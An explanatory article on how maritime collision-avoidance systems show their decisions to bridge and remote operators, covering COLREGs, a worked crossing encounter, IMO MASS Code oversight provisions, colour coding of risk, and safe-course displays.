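# Visualising AI Collision-Avoidance Decisions for Ship Bridge Operators: Colour Coding, Bounding Boxes and Route Displays

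## What the operator must judge and what the machine decides

A ship's collision avoidance system is software that uses sensor data to estimate which nearby vessels the ship might collide with, then proposes or carries out a manoeuvre to avoid them. On some ships it advises the navigating officer on the bridge, while on others it steers by itself and someone monitors the ship from a remote operations centre. In both cases a human operator has to check the system's decision and may have to overrule it. The operator does much of this from a screen, using colours that grade risk, maps of safe and unsafe courses, boxes around detected objects, drawn routes and short explanations.

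*MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes the shipping industry's move away from the idea of ships with nobody in charge, towards a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ship, and Kei is a vice president at ABS, a classification society, which sets and checks technical standards for ships. Trials are under way, including a Japanese project with four vessels and two remote operations centres, which Japan reported to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping (*Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, IMO, 2026).

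Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, point out that humans still monitor and back up the ships that regulators class as fully autonomous. They also repeat a common estimate, popular with advocates of automation, that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions. The estimate leaves out the collisions that officers prevented, which nobody counts.

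### How an officer avoids a collision

The COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, require the officer on watch to keep a look-out by sight, hearing and every other available means. The oldest test for danger needs only a compass. If the bearing of an approaching ship barely changes, the two ships are on a collision course.

Electronic instruments detect ships at longer range and calculate their movements. Radar plotting tracks each echo from sweep to sweep to work out the target's course and speed. To do this well, it needs a few minutes of steady echoes, which a small wooden boat in a rough sea may not return. AIS, the Automatic Identification System, lets ships broadcast their identity, position and movement by radio. It works round headlands where radar does not, but it carries only what the other ship transmits, and many fishing boats and yachts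 transmit nothing. ECDIS, the electronic chart display, shows the ship's own position, the planned route and the depth of water, often with radar and AIS targets on top. A careful officer compares all of these with the view outside.

Under Rule 15 of the COLREGs, when two power-driven vessels are crossing with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. OpenJurist's *33 USC 2015* reproduces the American inland version, which is the same as the international rule on this point. The vessel that must keep clear is called the give-way vessel. The other, called the stand-on vessel, must at first hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict its movement and steer around it.

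Rule 17, again in the American inland text in OpenJurist's *Subpart II*, allows the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not taking proper action. It must manoeuvre once the vessels are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself. In a crossing it should, if it can, avoid turning to port (left) for a vessel on its own port side. These rules apply only between vessels in sight of one another. In fog, different rules apply and no vessel has the stand-on role.

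The COLREGs give no figure for a safe passing distance or for how early a ship must act to avoid a collision. Officers judge both from experience and their master's standing orders, but a programmer has to set a number for each.

### One encounter, worked through

Officers usually express the danger as two quantities. CPA, the closest point of approach, is the smallest distance two ships will reach if both hold course and speed, and TCPA is the time until then. Let r be the target's position relative to own ship (the ship that has to decide) and v the target's velocity relative to own ship. After a time t the target will be at r + vt. The time at which that distance is smallest comes from setting the derivative of its square to zero:

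TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

Here r·v is the dot product, which is the product of the two east components plus the product of the two north components. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If v is zero, the distance never changes and TCPA has no meaning.

Suppose own ship is power-driven and steers 000° (due north) at 12 knots in clear weather. Target A, also power-driven, is 4.5 nautical miles to the east and 4.0 to the north, steering 270° (due west) at 12 knots. Vessel B is stopped 2.2 miles to the east and 3.2 to the north. The master wants to pass at least 1 mile from every vessel.

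For A, r is (4.5, 4.0) miles. The relative velocity v is (−12, −12) knots, because own ship's movement north makes A appear to move south as well as west. So r·v is −102 and |v|² is 288, which gives a TCPA of 102/288 of an hour, or 21 minutes, and a CPA of 0.35 miles. A lies on the starboard bow, so own ship must give way. If neither ship changes course or speed, own ship will cross half a mile ahead of A, which Rule 15 discourages. The compass test also indicates a risk of collision, because the bearing moves by only three degrees over the first ten minutes while the range falls from 6.0 miles to 3.2.

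B is harmless on the present course. It matters because it lies just where own ship would naturally turn.

| Own ship's course | Passing distance from A | Time until then | Passing distance from B | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000° (no change) | 0.35 miles | 21 min | 2.2 miles | 16 min |
| 030° | 1.2 miles | 17 min | 0.3 miles | 19 min |
| 060° | 2.7 miles | 14 min | 1.7 miles | 18 min |

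A turn to 030° takes own ship safely astern of A but then far too close to B. A turn to 060° clears both. Slowing to 6 knots on the old course would also clear both, A by 1.6 miles, if own ship could halve its speed at once, which a loaded cargo ship cannot do.

The figures assume an instant turn, made now. While own ship continues north, B's bearing moves steadily towards 060°. If the officer waits four minutes, a turn to 060° passes B at slightly less than the required mile, and after ten minutes that course points almost straight at B. The officer therefore has under four minutes to make this turn, and less on a real ship, which needs time to swing.

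### Six steps from sensor to rudder

A collision avoidance system reaches its answer in six steps. It first detects A and B using radar, AIS, cameras and perhaps lidar (laser ranging). It then tracks each ship by joining successive detections into one object with a position, course and speed, and matches A's radar echo with its AIS broadcast so that one ship does not appear as two. A small error in the tracked speed can change the CPA considerably. If A is making 13 knots rather than 12, the CPA is 0.11 miles; at 11 knots it is 0.61 miles.

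The software next predicts where each vessel will go. The simplest method extends each track in a straight line, as the CPA formula does. This is a fair guess for a stand-on vessel, but it fails if A turns for a reason unrelated to the encounter. The software then assesses risk by comparing the predicted distances and times with thresholds that its designers chose. It also classifies the encounter under the COLREGs as crossing, head-on or overtaking, and the ship's role as give-way or stand-on. It can then choose a manoeuvre, typically by testing many courses and speeds, discarding those that break a limit, and ranking the rest by a criterion such as distance off the planned route. Finally, it sends orders to the autopilot and engine and checks that the ship responds.

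Later steps cannot correct a failure of detection. Suppose B is a small fibreglass boat with no AIS, and the system has no track for it. The system then ranks 030° as the better turn, since it clears A by more than the required mile and keeps own ship closer to its route. The calculation is correct, but the manoeuvre is dangerous because it does not account for B. An operator who can see B from the bridge or in a camera image can catch the omission, and it helps a great deal if the display also shows clearly that the system has not counted B.

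The system may also have B on its list but treat 0.3 miles as acceptable, or it may have misidentified which ship gives way. In those cases the inputs are fine, and the operator has to check the system's decision instead.

### Advice and supervised action

The consequences of an undetected mistake depend on who makes the turn. With an advisory system, the ship holds its course until the officer alters it, so a distracted officer who ignores even good advice stays on 000° and passes A at 0.35 miles. With supervised automatic action, the system alters course unless the operator stops it, so a distracted operator lets the turn to 030° go ahead even if B is in plain view.

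For remote operation, Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, in which the operator steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors the ship and steps in only when necessary. Some supervisors evaluate the incoming information and decide for themselves whether to take over, while others stand by until the system requests help. The stand-by role is more worrying in an encounter like this, because a system with no track for B has nothing to trigger a request.

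### Situation awareness, transparency and explainability

Whoever has to overrule a machine needs to know what is going on. Researchers call this situation awareness, and the usual definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, whom the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes. It has three levels:

1. Perceiving what is around. The operator has noticed both A and B.
2. Understanding what it means. A is crossing from starboard, so own ship gives way, and B limits how.
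3. Projecting what will happen next. After a turn to 030°, own ship will be 0.3 miles from B in 19 minutes.

A person can have the first level without the others. An operator may see B on the radar screen without connecting it with the proposed turn. People who only watch an automatic system are especially likely to lose track of what is happening, because displays are poor, their vigilance declines and they no longer do the work that kept them engaged.

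Endsley argues in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* that a person working with AI needs awareness of the task, of the AI itself and of the teamwork between them. On the bridge, that means knowing where the traffic is, whether the system has tracked all of it, and whether the operator or the system is about to turn the ship.

A display serves these needs through transparency and explainability. Transparency means showing what the system perceives, what it is doing and what it will do next, such as the tracked targets and the intended 060° course. Explainability means showing why the system chose that action, including the aims behind it. For example, it chose 060° because 030° would pass too close to B and the software must keep every vessel a mile away. According to Endsley, transparency concerns the present and near future and supports situation awareness better than explainability does. Explainability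 mostly concerns the past and helps people build a mental model, a working idea of how the system tends to behave. Conference slides from the National Academies (2019) make a similar distinction, placing transparency in the operator's real-time interface and explanation largely outside it.

The line between what the operator judges and what the machine decides is less sharp at sea than in a car. A driver has no time to read a reason before the brakes come on, but an officer with 21 minutes until the closest approach can read one before the turn. An explanation that arrives early enough can directly support the second and third levels of awareness, because it concerns what is about to happen. The four-minute window in this encounter still leaves little time to read a long explanation. Some designers divide the information into transparency layers, groups of display elements that each show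 one stage of the processing, so that the operator does not have to take in everything at once.

### The IMO code

International guidance now covers the operator's role. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument for cargo ships, so most of its provisions use the word "should" (IMO, 2026).

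The central passage is section 8.7, on human oversight. Crew and remote operators should be able to understand and interpret the system's output, supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override if required. They should have ample time and sufficient information to establish situational awareness, which the Code defines by the same three levels. A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation.

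Later chapters add detail:

- On understanding, the software should deliver accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information. The navigation system should make its information and all its analysis accessible as necessary, and an alert should show at least its cause when the operator asks.
- On verifying, operators should be able to check the accuracy of the output at any time during operations, with the help of timely indicators of task status.
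- On overriding, the means should be simple to operate, independent of the systems they control, and immediate in effect.

Under another provision in the navigation chapter, which applies to vessel B, action to avoid a collision should not result in another situation that presents intolerable risk. A turn to 030° would fail that test if the risk assessment treats a 0.3-mile pass as intolerable. Like the COLREGs, the Code does not specify a minimum passing distance, so others must set it.

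The Code gives designers little guidance on screens. It is technology neutral on principle, and its chapters on oversight and navigation prescribe no colour, symbol or layout. Its paragraph on transparency and explainability covers all decision-making processes but concentrates on whether the relevant personnel understand the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates. A company could probably satisfy much of that with manuals, audits and training, even if the display never showed why the system chose 060° over 030°.

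It is also unclear how far the Code applies to conventional ships. Its preamble excludes ships that merely have enhanced automation, yet includes technology "augmenting or replacing" what the crew would otherwise do. A purely advisory system on a conventional ship seems to fall outside the Code, but a flag state could interpret the wording differently. An older IMO scale sorted ships into four degrees, from decision support for a crew on board to full autonomy. The Code's definitions instead use modes of operation, which may change between phases of a voyage. This suits collision avoidance better, since a system might advise the crew near a port and steer the same ship itself in open water.

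IMO has postponed decisions on human-automation interaction. Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on it to the Code, but IMO records that the committee preferred to consider the matter during an "experience-building phase", in which governments try out the Code and report back. The working group then ran out of time to discuss how to run that phase, and the committee deferred the discussion to its next session.

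That session will run from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so as of early December the committee has decided nothing further. The draft instructions for its working group include a framework for the trial phase, a reporting template and another look at the Saudi paper. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

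### What researchers had tried by 2023

The regulator offers so little guidance on display design that designers have to turn to research. In 2024, Madsen and Kim reviewed peer-reviewed articles on the transparency or accountability of AI decisions on autonomous ships. They searched three databases for articles published between January 2012 and September 2023, and kept 22 of 111 candidates. Thirteen covered strategies, such as human factors, risk management and design principles; eight covered visualisation; and four covered technology, such as ships sending each other their intended routes. A few articles fell into more than one category.

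Madsen and Kim sorted the visual techniques into colour coding, bounding boxes and route displays. Colour coding grades targets or whole sectors of sea by risk, so A or the courses around 030° might turn red. Bounding boxes outline the objects that the system has detected, in a camera image or on a chart or radar screen, so the operator could see whether it has detected B. Route displays show the manoeuvre that the system recommends or intends. The reviewers noted that a box alone does not show how the system has evaluated the object inside it, and that a drawn route may be self-explanatory in a simple encounter but puzzle the operator in a complicated one. In that case, the operator may override a sound decision.

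Madsen and Kim's most important finding is that none of the 22 publications had measured how the proposed technique affected situation awareness, although many invoked the term and a few defined it. Any claim in these publications that a colour scheme or a route line improves situation awareness therefore rests on the designers' reasoning or on users' comments. Most of the work concerned remote operations centres, but Madsen and Kim saw no reason why these aids would help less on a crewed bridge. The sample is small, and because the search ended in September 2023, it excludes later experiments, including those on whether operators follow good advice and reject bad advice.

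## Colour coding of targets and risk

Colour coding is the easiest of these techniques to add to an existing radar or chart screen. The software colours each target's symbol according to some property of the target, so an operator can find one orange ship among thirty grey ones without reading any figures. The designer first has to decide which property the colour represents. It could be how dangerous the target is, whether the system has detected it, whether it influenced the proposed manoeuvre, or how urgently the operator must respond.

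These four properties come apart in the worked encounter, where A crosses from starboard and B lies stopped to the north-east.

| Property | A | B, if tracked | B, if not tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger on the present course | Passes at 0.35 miles in 21 minutes | Passes at 2.2 miles | Not calculated |
| Detection | Tracked | Tracked | No track |
| Influence on the proposed turn | Makes a turn necessary | Raises it from 030° to 060° | None, so the system proposes 030° |
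| Alert | Alarm once A is inside the alarm limits | None | None |

A display that colours targets by danger gives B a safe colour, such as green, which is correct for the present course. But the system proposes turning to 060° rather than 030° only because of B. An operator who sees one dangerous ship, one green ship and a proposed 60° turn could reasonably conclude that the system is overreacting and steer 030° instead.

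The system cannot colour-code the risk from a ship it is not tracking. If the display also leaves safe targets uncoloured, they look much like untracked ships, which is a good reason to give safe targets their own visible mark.

Some designers have used colour to show detection rather than risk. In 2013, Abu-Tair and Naeem presented a display for an unmanned boat that marked objects in green if they were within the sensor's forward view, and in red with question marks if the boat had detected them earlier and was now only predicting their positions. A ship dead ahead and closing fast would therefore appear in green.

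Ordinary marine radars mostly use shape to show target status and risk. In one radar manual, *Tracked Target (TT) Operation*, a broken circle surrounds an echo during the first minute of tracking, when the target's course and speed are still unreliable. A solid circle replaces it once tracking is steady, and the symbol flashes red if the target is going to pass too close.

Danger and urgency differ too. Du et al. designed an alert system for stand-on vessels that sorts conflicts into nine classes of severity, based partly on how much room the ship has left to manoeuvre. The system combines severity with the stage of the encounter to give one of four alert levels. In the worked encounter, A is the stand-on vessel, and its officer's duty changes from holding course to taking action even if the predicted distance stays at 0.35 miles. The case studies covered open water in good visibility, so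 they offer little guidance for a crowded strait.

### From a continuous risk to five colours

Most proposals use colour to show danger. Ożoga and Montewka (2018), in *Towards a decision support system for maritime navigation on heavily trafficked basins*, proposed an overlay for radar plotting or ECDIS screens with five colours, running from no hazard to extreme danger. CPA and TCPA determine the colour, and the overlay also marks the sectors into which own ship can safely turn. Zhao, Sunikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Toward an online decision support system to improve collision risk assessment*, coloured each target ship by its collision risk, marked where collisions could happen, and drew a red circle for the ship domain, the area around a ship that should stay clear of other traffic. In the worked encounter, a collision mark would appear about four miles ahead, where own ship's track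 crosses A's.

Colour coding by collision risk needs both the distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time until it (TCPA). A predicted pass of 0.35 miles calls for no action if it is two hours away, and a ship two minutes from its closest point is harmless if that point is three miles away. The software therefore either compares CPA and TCPA with separate limits or combines them into one danger score, in some systems with a neural network, and divides the score into levels.

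In a hypothetical set of colour limits based on the master's one-mile rule, ships that have already passed are green.

| Colour | CPA | TCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 miles or more | Any |
| Yellow-green | 1 to 2 miles | Any |
| Yellow | Under 1 mile | Over 20 minutes |
| Orange | Under 1 mile | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Red | Under 1 mile | Under 10 minutes |

Target A starts yellow. It turns orange after a little over a minute, when its TCPA drops below 20 minutes, and red after eleven minutes. Target B stays green the whole time.

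Nothing on the screen changes colour when the four-minute window for the turn to 060° closes. Target A has already been orange for some time and stays orange for another seven minutes. The colours are correct for the limits set, but those limits are based on the time left before A's closest approach, so the colours don't show how long the officer has left to make the turn, which the officer needs to know.

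If the operator turns to 030° at once, A becomes yellow-green, but B goes from green to orange while the ship is still turning. The operator therefore learns the reason for the larger turn only after starting the smaller one. A designer can prevent this by also colouring the targets for any course the operator is considering, so that B appears orange for 030° before the turn begins. Alternatively, the designer can keep the danger colours unchanged and add a separate mark to every target that affected the decision.

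Reducing CPA and TCPA to five colours also loses most of the information in them. Under these limits, a ship due to pass at 0.9 miles in nine minutes is red, while A, due to pass at 0.35 miles, starts yellow, even though many officers would accept the 0.9-mile pass and none would accept A's. Showing the CPA and TCPA beside each coloured symbol solves this problem but adds some clutter.

### Flicker at a threshold

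If the operator hesitates and own ship steadies on 060° after three minutes and fifty seconds, B will pass at almost exactly one mile, the boundary between yellow-green and orange.

The calculated distance fluctuates constantly. With B 3.3 miles away, each degree of error in own ship's course moves the predicted CPA by about 0.05 miles. A swell that swings the course two degrees to either side therefore moves the CPA between roughly 0.9 and 1.1 miles. Five successive readings might be 1.04, 0.97, 1.03, 0.96 and 1.05 miles. With a single limit at one mile, B would change colour four times, although nothing about the encounter had changed.

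The usual cure is to set separate limits for entering and leaving a colour, which engineers call hysteresis. Let d be the latest CPA:

- If d is under 1.0 miles, B becomes orange.
- If d is over 1.15 miles, B becomes yellow-green.
- If d is anywhere between, B keeps the colour it has.

The same five readings now change B's colour only once, at the second reading, and B then stays orange. The gap has to be wider than the ordinary noise in the readings, so a small ship in a rough sea needs a wider gap than a large ship in calm water.

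The gap is safer above the master's limit than below it. Limits of 0.85 and 1.0 miles would also stop the flicker, but a ship predicted to pass at 0.9 miles could then keep its safe colour indefinitely. Limits of 1.0 and 1.15 miles avoid this, but a target's colour still depends on its history. If two ships are both due to pass at 1.1 miles, one can be orange because its predicted distance was recently 0.9 miles, while the other is yellow-green because it was recently predicted to pass at 1.3. An operator who compares them may suspect a fault.

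Averaging the readings over about a minute also steadies the colour, but it delays the colour change if A really does alter course, which is when the operator most needs that change.

### What colours already mean on a bridge

Officers using a new collision display already know what colours mean on their other screens. IMO's *Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-Related Information on Shipborne Navigational Displays* (2004) set out general principles for every display on a ship's bridge. One is that colours used to distinguish items should all differ clearly from one another, which counts against putting yellow-green next to yellow.

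IMO assigns red to alarms and yellow to warnings. An alarm flashes and sounds until someone acknowledges it, then the sound stops and the red becomes steady. Only unacknowledged alarms may flash. Normal conditions need no colour, though manufacturers may use green.

Under the same rules, red and yellow also mark bad data. Yellow marks information of low integrity, meaning it is doubtful, and red marks invalid information. So if A appears in yellow, the officer may take it for a moderate danger or for a poor radar track. These call for different responses, since a doubtful track needs checking before anyone relies on its CPA.

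IMO's *Amendments to the Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-Related Information* (2019) revised the rules on grouping, wording and icons but did not change the colours. IMO recommends that governments apply the amended version to radar, ECDIS and integrated navigation systems installed since January 2024, and to all other navigational displays on the bridge installed since July 2025. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2024) gives manufacturers the matching test methods and required results.

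IMO has separate rules for managing bridge alerts, which date from 2010. They rank alerts as emergency alarms, alarms, warnings and cautions. The standard icons differ in shape as well as colour: a red triangle for an alarm, a yellowish-orange circle for a warning and a yellow square for a caution.

A five-colour risk scale can easily conflict with these alerts. Suppose the radar on own ship sounds its CPA alarm for any target due to pass within a mile in the next 15 minutes. Ship A sets off the alarm after about six minutes, and its radar symbol flashes red. Under the invented limits above, the collision display keeps A orange for another five minutes. The officer then sees the same ship in different colours on two screens and cannot tell from the colours that only the limits differ.

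### The conflict over red

The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) sets the colours and symbols for electronic charts. In notes on a revision of its chart symbols, it recorded that IMO allows red only for alarms on ECDIS. IHO therefore created a new object to highlight other things on the chart that need attention.

That is a strict reading. IMO says red "should be used for coding of alarm related information", which does not quite exclude other uses, and IMO itself also assigns red to invalid data. Practice is looser still, with ECDIS commonly drawing the planned route in red. The radar manual mentioned earlier shows a red cross for a lost target, and Zhao and colleagues draw their ship domain in red.

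Own ship's screen would show the planned route as a red line running north and, later, a red A to the right of it. An operator who misreads the line as a warning comes to no harm, because this route does lead into danger. But if the operator accepts the turn to 060° and the new course becomes the planned route, the display will show the safe route in red, and the operator may misread that as a warning too.

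Red also means port at sea. At night the officer on own ship sees A's red port sidelight, and a red light to starboard traditionally means that one must keep clear, so the red on the screen matches the light outside. From A's bridge, own ship shows a green sidelight, but a danger display there would colour it red. This probably doesn't confuse anyone with much sea time, but it might confuse someone ashore who learned the job from screens.

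The most defensible rule is to turn a target red only when it sets off the CPA alarm, using the limits that the officer has set on the radar. Red then has one meaning for targets, and the AI display and the radar always show the same targets in alarm. This leaves less room for fine grades of risk, since yellow is already used for warnings and doubtful data, and three grades (normal, warning and alarm) may be the most that target symbols can show clearly. Van de Merwe's radar mock-ups, which colour targets red and orange, use a similarly small set of colours. A designer who wants more detail can show the CPA as a number.

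### Night screens and colour vision

The bridge is kept dark at night so that the officer can see outside. Eyes take up to half an hour to adapt fully to darkness, and a bright screen undoes much of that adaptation in moments. IMO therefore asks for light symbols on a dark, non-reflecting background at night, and for colours that suit daylight, dusk and night.

Electronic charts use a separate colour palette for each lighting condition, such as day or night. The chart software gives every colour a five-letter name and looks up the screen colour in the palette in use. *Colour Tables*, documentation from the charting software maker Teledyne CARIS, lists the values for CHMGD, a bright magenta by day. Its red component, on a scale of 0 to 255, drops from 232 in the day palette to 88 in the night palette.

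Dimming a display makes its colours harder to tell apart, so a risk scale that is clear by day may not be clear at night. The IHO made the ability to show a pattern over shallow water compulsory on ECDIS because changes in the depth shades are harder to detect in the night palette. The designer of a risk scale has to choose each colour separately for the day, dusk and night palettes, and test all the colours against each other in each palette.

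Transparent overlays, such as coloured sectors of safe and unsafe courses, also change colour as they blend with the background. Pure yellow (RGB 255, 255, 0) at 50% opacity over a blue sea (100, 180, 255) becomes yellow-green (about 178, 218, 128). On the invented scale above, the operator would read a moderate danger as a low one.

Poor colour vision is less of a problem among deck officers than it would be in most workplaces. Roughly one man in twelve has some difficulty telling red from green, but the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) requires deck officers to meet a colour-vision standard because they must identify other ships by their red, green and white lights. A company that hires operators for a remote centre from outside the profession would have to test their colour vision or design displays for those who would fail.

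Glare or a badly adjusted monitor can make colours hard to tell apart even for someone with good colour vision, so IMO wants colour to be combined with another attribute of the symbol, such as size, shape or orientation. In the worked encounter, A could have a thicker outline when it becomes a warning and a different shape when it becomes an alarm, with the CPA in figures beside it. A simple check is to view the screen in greyscale. If the operator can no longer pick out the most dangerous ship, the display relies too much on colour.

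Research on machinery screens gives another reason to use text. *Towards consistent SCADA mimic colour practices* (Rossi, 2026) describes an experiment by Boulhic and colleagues on mock engine-room displays, with 20 novices and 19 maritime students who had sailed. When the maritime students met an unfamiliar code that used two colours for each pipe, they relied on the text labels and what they already knew. Novices who had one colour for each fluid noticed alarms better when the researchers halved the saturation of the pipe colours, and they identified the fluids just as well. Charts differ from pipe diagrams, but they also combine a permanent background with occasional alarms, so muted colours for the sea, the land and harmless traffic would probably make a red A easier to spot.

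### One scheme or several

All these rules for shipborne displays favour a single set of colours, but the limited evidence from users suggests that they want more than one. *Analysis and Visualization of Vessels' RElative MOtion (REMO)* (Ban and Kim, 2023) describes a prototype for vessel traffic services, the shore stations that monitor and advise ships in busy waters. The prototype used AIS data to calculate each vessel's relative speed, change in speed and direction for each unit of time, and drew the results on an electronic chart. Users interviewed in depth asked for more than one colour scheme. They also wanted changes to the size, position, colour and transparency of the vessel track symbols, and more landmarks on the chart.

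These officers, like operators in a remote operations centre, watch several ships from a distance. But Ban and Kim ran a pilot study of readability and ease of use. Users said what they would like, but the study did not measure whether a second colour scheme helped them notice a dangerous ship sooner. A second scheme could delay them if one operator hands over to another who uses different colours.

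Shore stations have long chosen their own display colours. IALA's *Draft Guideline on Portrayal of VTS Information* records that many stations, following their operators' preference, have shown the sea in shades of blue that darken with depth. IALA is the international body for marine aids to navigation. Nautical charts generally do the reverse, showing shallow water in blue and deep water in a pale colour. A ship's officer who took a job ashore could therefore mistake the dark blue for shallow water.

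IALA's *Revised Guideline G1177 Portrayal of VTS Information* recommends that information common to ships and shore stations look similar on both, although shore stations may need different or additional information. This seems right for remote operation too, where IMO's display standards do not strictly apply because they cover screens on a ship's bridge. An operator ashore and an officer aboard may have to discuss A over the radio, so "the red one" needs to refer to the same target on both displays.

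Operators' attachment to familiar colours is an obstacle to any common scheme. Rossi, who works at the marine and energy equipment maker Wärtsilä, tested three versions of a machinery display with ten professionals there. Marine participants found the version that followed the colour guidelines most closely more usable, but those from the energy business, who were attached to their existing colours, found it less usable. Both groups broadly accepted a compromise. With ten people from one company, the result is only suggestive, but it supports fixing the few colours that signal danger and letting operators adjust other settings, such as the brightness of the chart or the transparency of a ship's past track.

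## Maps of safe and unsafe courses

A display can colour the courses open to own ship instead of colouring the targets. In the worked encounter, target B stayed green until own ship had started turning towards it, but a ring of courses drawn around own ship would show 030° in red from the start. Every other course that passes within a mile of A or B would also be red.

### Working out which courses are unsafe

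To an observer on the target's deck, own ship appears to move at its own velocity minus the target's. If own ship's velocity is u and the target's is c, that apparent velocity is u − c. Own ship will pass too close if u − c points nearly at the target. How nearly depends on the distance to the target, d, and the required passing distance, R. A line from own ship that just touches a circle of radius R around the target makes an angle of arcsin(R/d) with the line to the target itself. A velocity is therefore unsafe if

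angle between (u − c) and r < arcsin(R/d)

where r, as before, is the target's position relative to own ship. Engineers call the set of all unsafe velocities the velocity obstacle, a term from robotics. On a graph with speed east along one axis and speed north along the other, it is a cone with its tip at the target's own velocity.

B is stopped, so c is zero and u − c is own ship's velocity. B lies 3.9 miles away on a bearing of 034.5°, and arcsin(R/d) is 14.9°. B therefore blocks courses from about 020° to 049°, whatever own ship's speed.

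A lies 6.0 miles away on a bearing of 048.4°, and the angle is 9.6°, so u − c must not point between about 039° and 058°. Subtracting A's velocity, which is 12 knots west, is the same as adding 12 knots east. Own ship also makes 12 knots, so u − c is the sum of two arrows of equal length, one along own ship's course C and one due east. The sum points halfway between them, and C is unsafe if

39° < (C + 90°)/2 < 58°

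This gives −12° < C < 26°, so A blocks courses from 348° through north to 026°. Together the two vessels block all courses from 348° through north to 049°, so the first safe course to starboard is about 050°. A turn of only 13° to port, to 347°, would also clear both by a mile, but it would take own ship across A's bow, which Rule 15 discourages.

Bole and Dineley (2016), in *Radar and ARPA Manual*, show how to draw the same sector by hand on a radar plot (ARPA is the automatic radar plotting aid). The officer draws two tangents from the target to a circle with the radius of the required CPA, then moves both lines, without turning them, to the tip of the target's velocity arrow. Own ship is safe if the tip of its velocity arrow falls outside the sector. For a later manoeuvre, the officer starts from the target's predicted position instead.

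In the worked encounter, the first safe starboard course is 050° now, 061° after four minutes and 072° after seven. As own ship continues north, the edge of the red sector moves to the right. The operator can see from this movement that the proposed 060° is about to become unsafe, which the colours on the targets did not show.

### Adding speed

A ring applies to one speed only. A course-speed diagram puts course on one axis and speed on the other, so it also shows what slowing down would do.

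| Own ship's speed | Courses A blocks | Courses B blocks | Nearest safe course from north to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 knots | 348° to 026° | 020° to 049° | 050° |
| 9 knots | 283° to 013° | 020° to 049° | 014°, in a gap that ends at 019° |
| 6 knots | None | 020° to 049° | 000°, no turn needed |

At 6 knots, own ship is too slow to come within a mile of A on any course, provided A keeps to its present course. At 9 knots, a narrow gap opens between the two blocked sectors. Steering into this gap is a poor choice because a small error in either track would close it, and because under Rule 8 of the COLREGs, changes of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice.

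The diagram can also show dangers that are too distant to matter yet. At 9 knots on 290°, own ship would almost hit A, but only after 77 minutes. Designers can leave out conflicts beyond a chosen time or distance. If they use a time limit, they also have to choose which event to measure the time to. Lenart (2015) proposed using the time until the target reaches the safe distance instead of TCPA. On own ship's present course, A comes within a mile after 18 minutes, three minutes before the closest approach.

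### Danger areas on early radars

Tiblin (1972), in *Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*, described an early radar from the American electronics company Sperry Rand that marked the point of possible collision with each target on the radar picture. The collision point is where the two ships would meet if own ship steered for that point at its present speed. Around each point, the system drew a predicted area of danger (PAD). In the worked example, target A's collision point is four miles ahead and half a mile to the right of own ship's track, and target B's is at B's own position. The officer looks for a course line that misses every area.

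The patent *Collision avoidance apparatus* explains that a CPA figure describes only the present course and does not show the operator which other headings to avoid. It adds that some earlier devices calculated the CPA for a trial heading, but that trying headings one after another is slow. In *A Modern Collision Avoidance Display Technique*, Riggs (1975), of Sperry's marine division, called the company's display "a radical departure from conventional practice" and argued that crowded waters required such a departure.

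Sperry tested two earlier versions at sea on tankers, but a later trial on the American aircraft carrier USS *Ranger* was more informative. *Collision Avoidance System (CAS)* (Sass and Williams, 1982) describes this trial of a Sperry system that drew six-sided danger areas. Human factors engineers interviewed the crew, and one watched the system in use during a Pacific deployment. The officers liked the system as a whole but used the danger areas very little. They preferred vectors, the lines that show each target's movement, and usually chose movement relative to own ship because they had trained with it. Sass and Williams also warned that the danger areas could become confusing in heavy traffic, and recommended vectors as the Navy's main display.

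Because the system calculated danger for every possible heading, its alarm sometimes sounded for a collision that could happen only if the ship turned. The officers kept the volume too low to hear. In the worked encounter, such an alarm might sound for B while own ship was still heading safely past it. A better design would show unsafe courses silently and sound an alarm only for the present course or one that the operator proposes.

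Danger areas never became standard. Juszkiewicz (2018), in *Analysis of the form of presentation of graphic-tracked target data*, notes that vectors are still the only graphic form that radars must offer, and that other forms are acceptable but much less common. Some equipment still displays danger areas, however. Raymarine's *Predicted areas of danger* describes a current version for the company's chart displays, which uses the present course and speed of both vessels to draw zones of increased collision risk.

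### Lenart's diagram and the simulator trials

In 1983 Lenart proposed drawing the collision threat parameter area, a region of dangerous velocities, for use with computerised radar or a manual plot. The proposal was theoretical. *Measuring Ship Collision Risk in a Dense Traffic Environment* treats Lenart's area, the collision danger sector of Pedersen, Inoue and Tsugane, and the velocity obstacle as different names for the same algorithm.

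Pedersen, Inoue and Tsugane (2002), in *On Decision Making in Connection with Optimal Anti-collision Manoeuvres*, tested a display that drew a cone for each target. Own ship was in danger if the tip of its velocity arrow lay inside a cone. Four experienced navigators of high-speed craft and four licensed students took a simulated craft through crowded Osaka Bay at 45 knots in poor visibility. They judged avoiding manoeuvres better with the cones than with a standard radar plotting aid.

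This result is encouraging, but it comes from only eight people in an extreme setting, so it provides little evidence about a cargo ship at 12 knots in clear weather. Poor visibility also suits a display that doesn't show who must give way, because no vessel has the stand-on role in fog.

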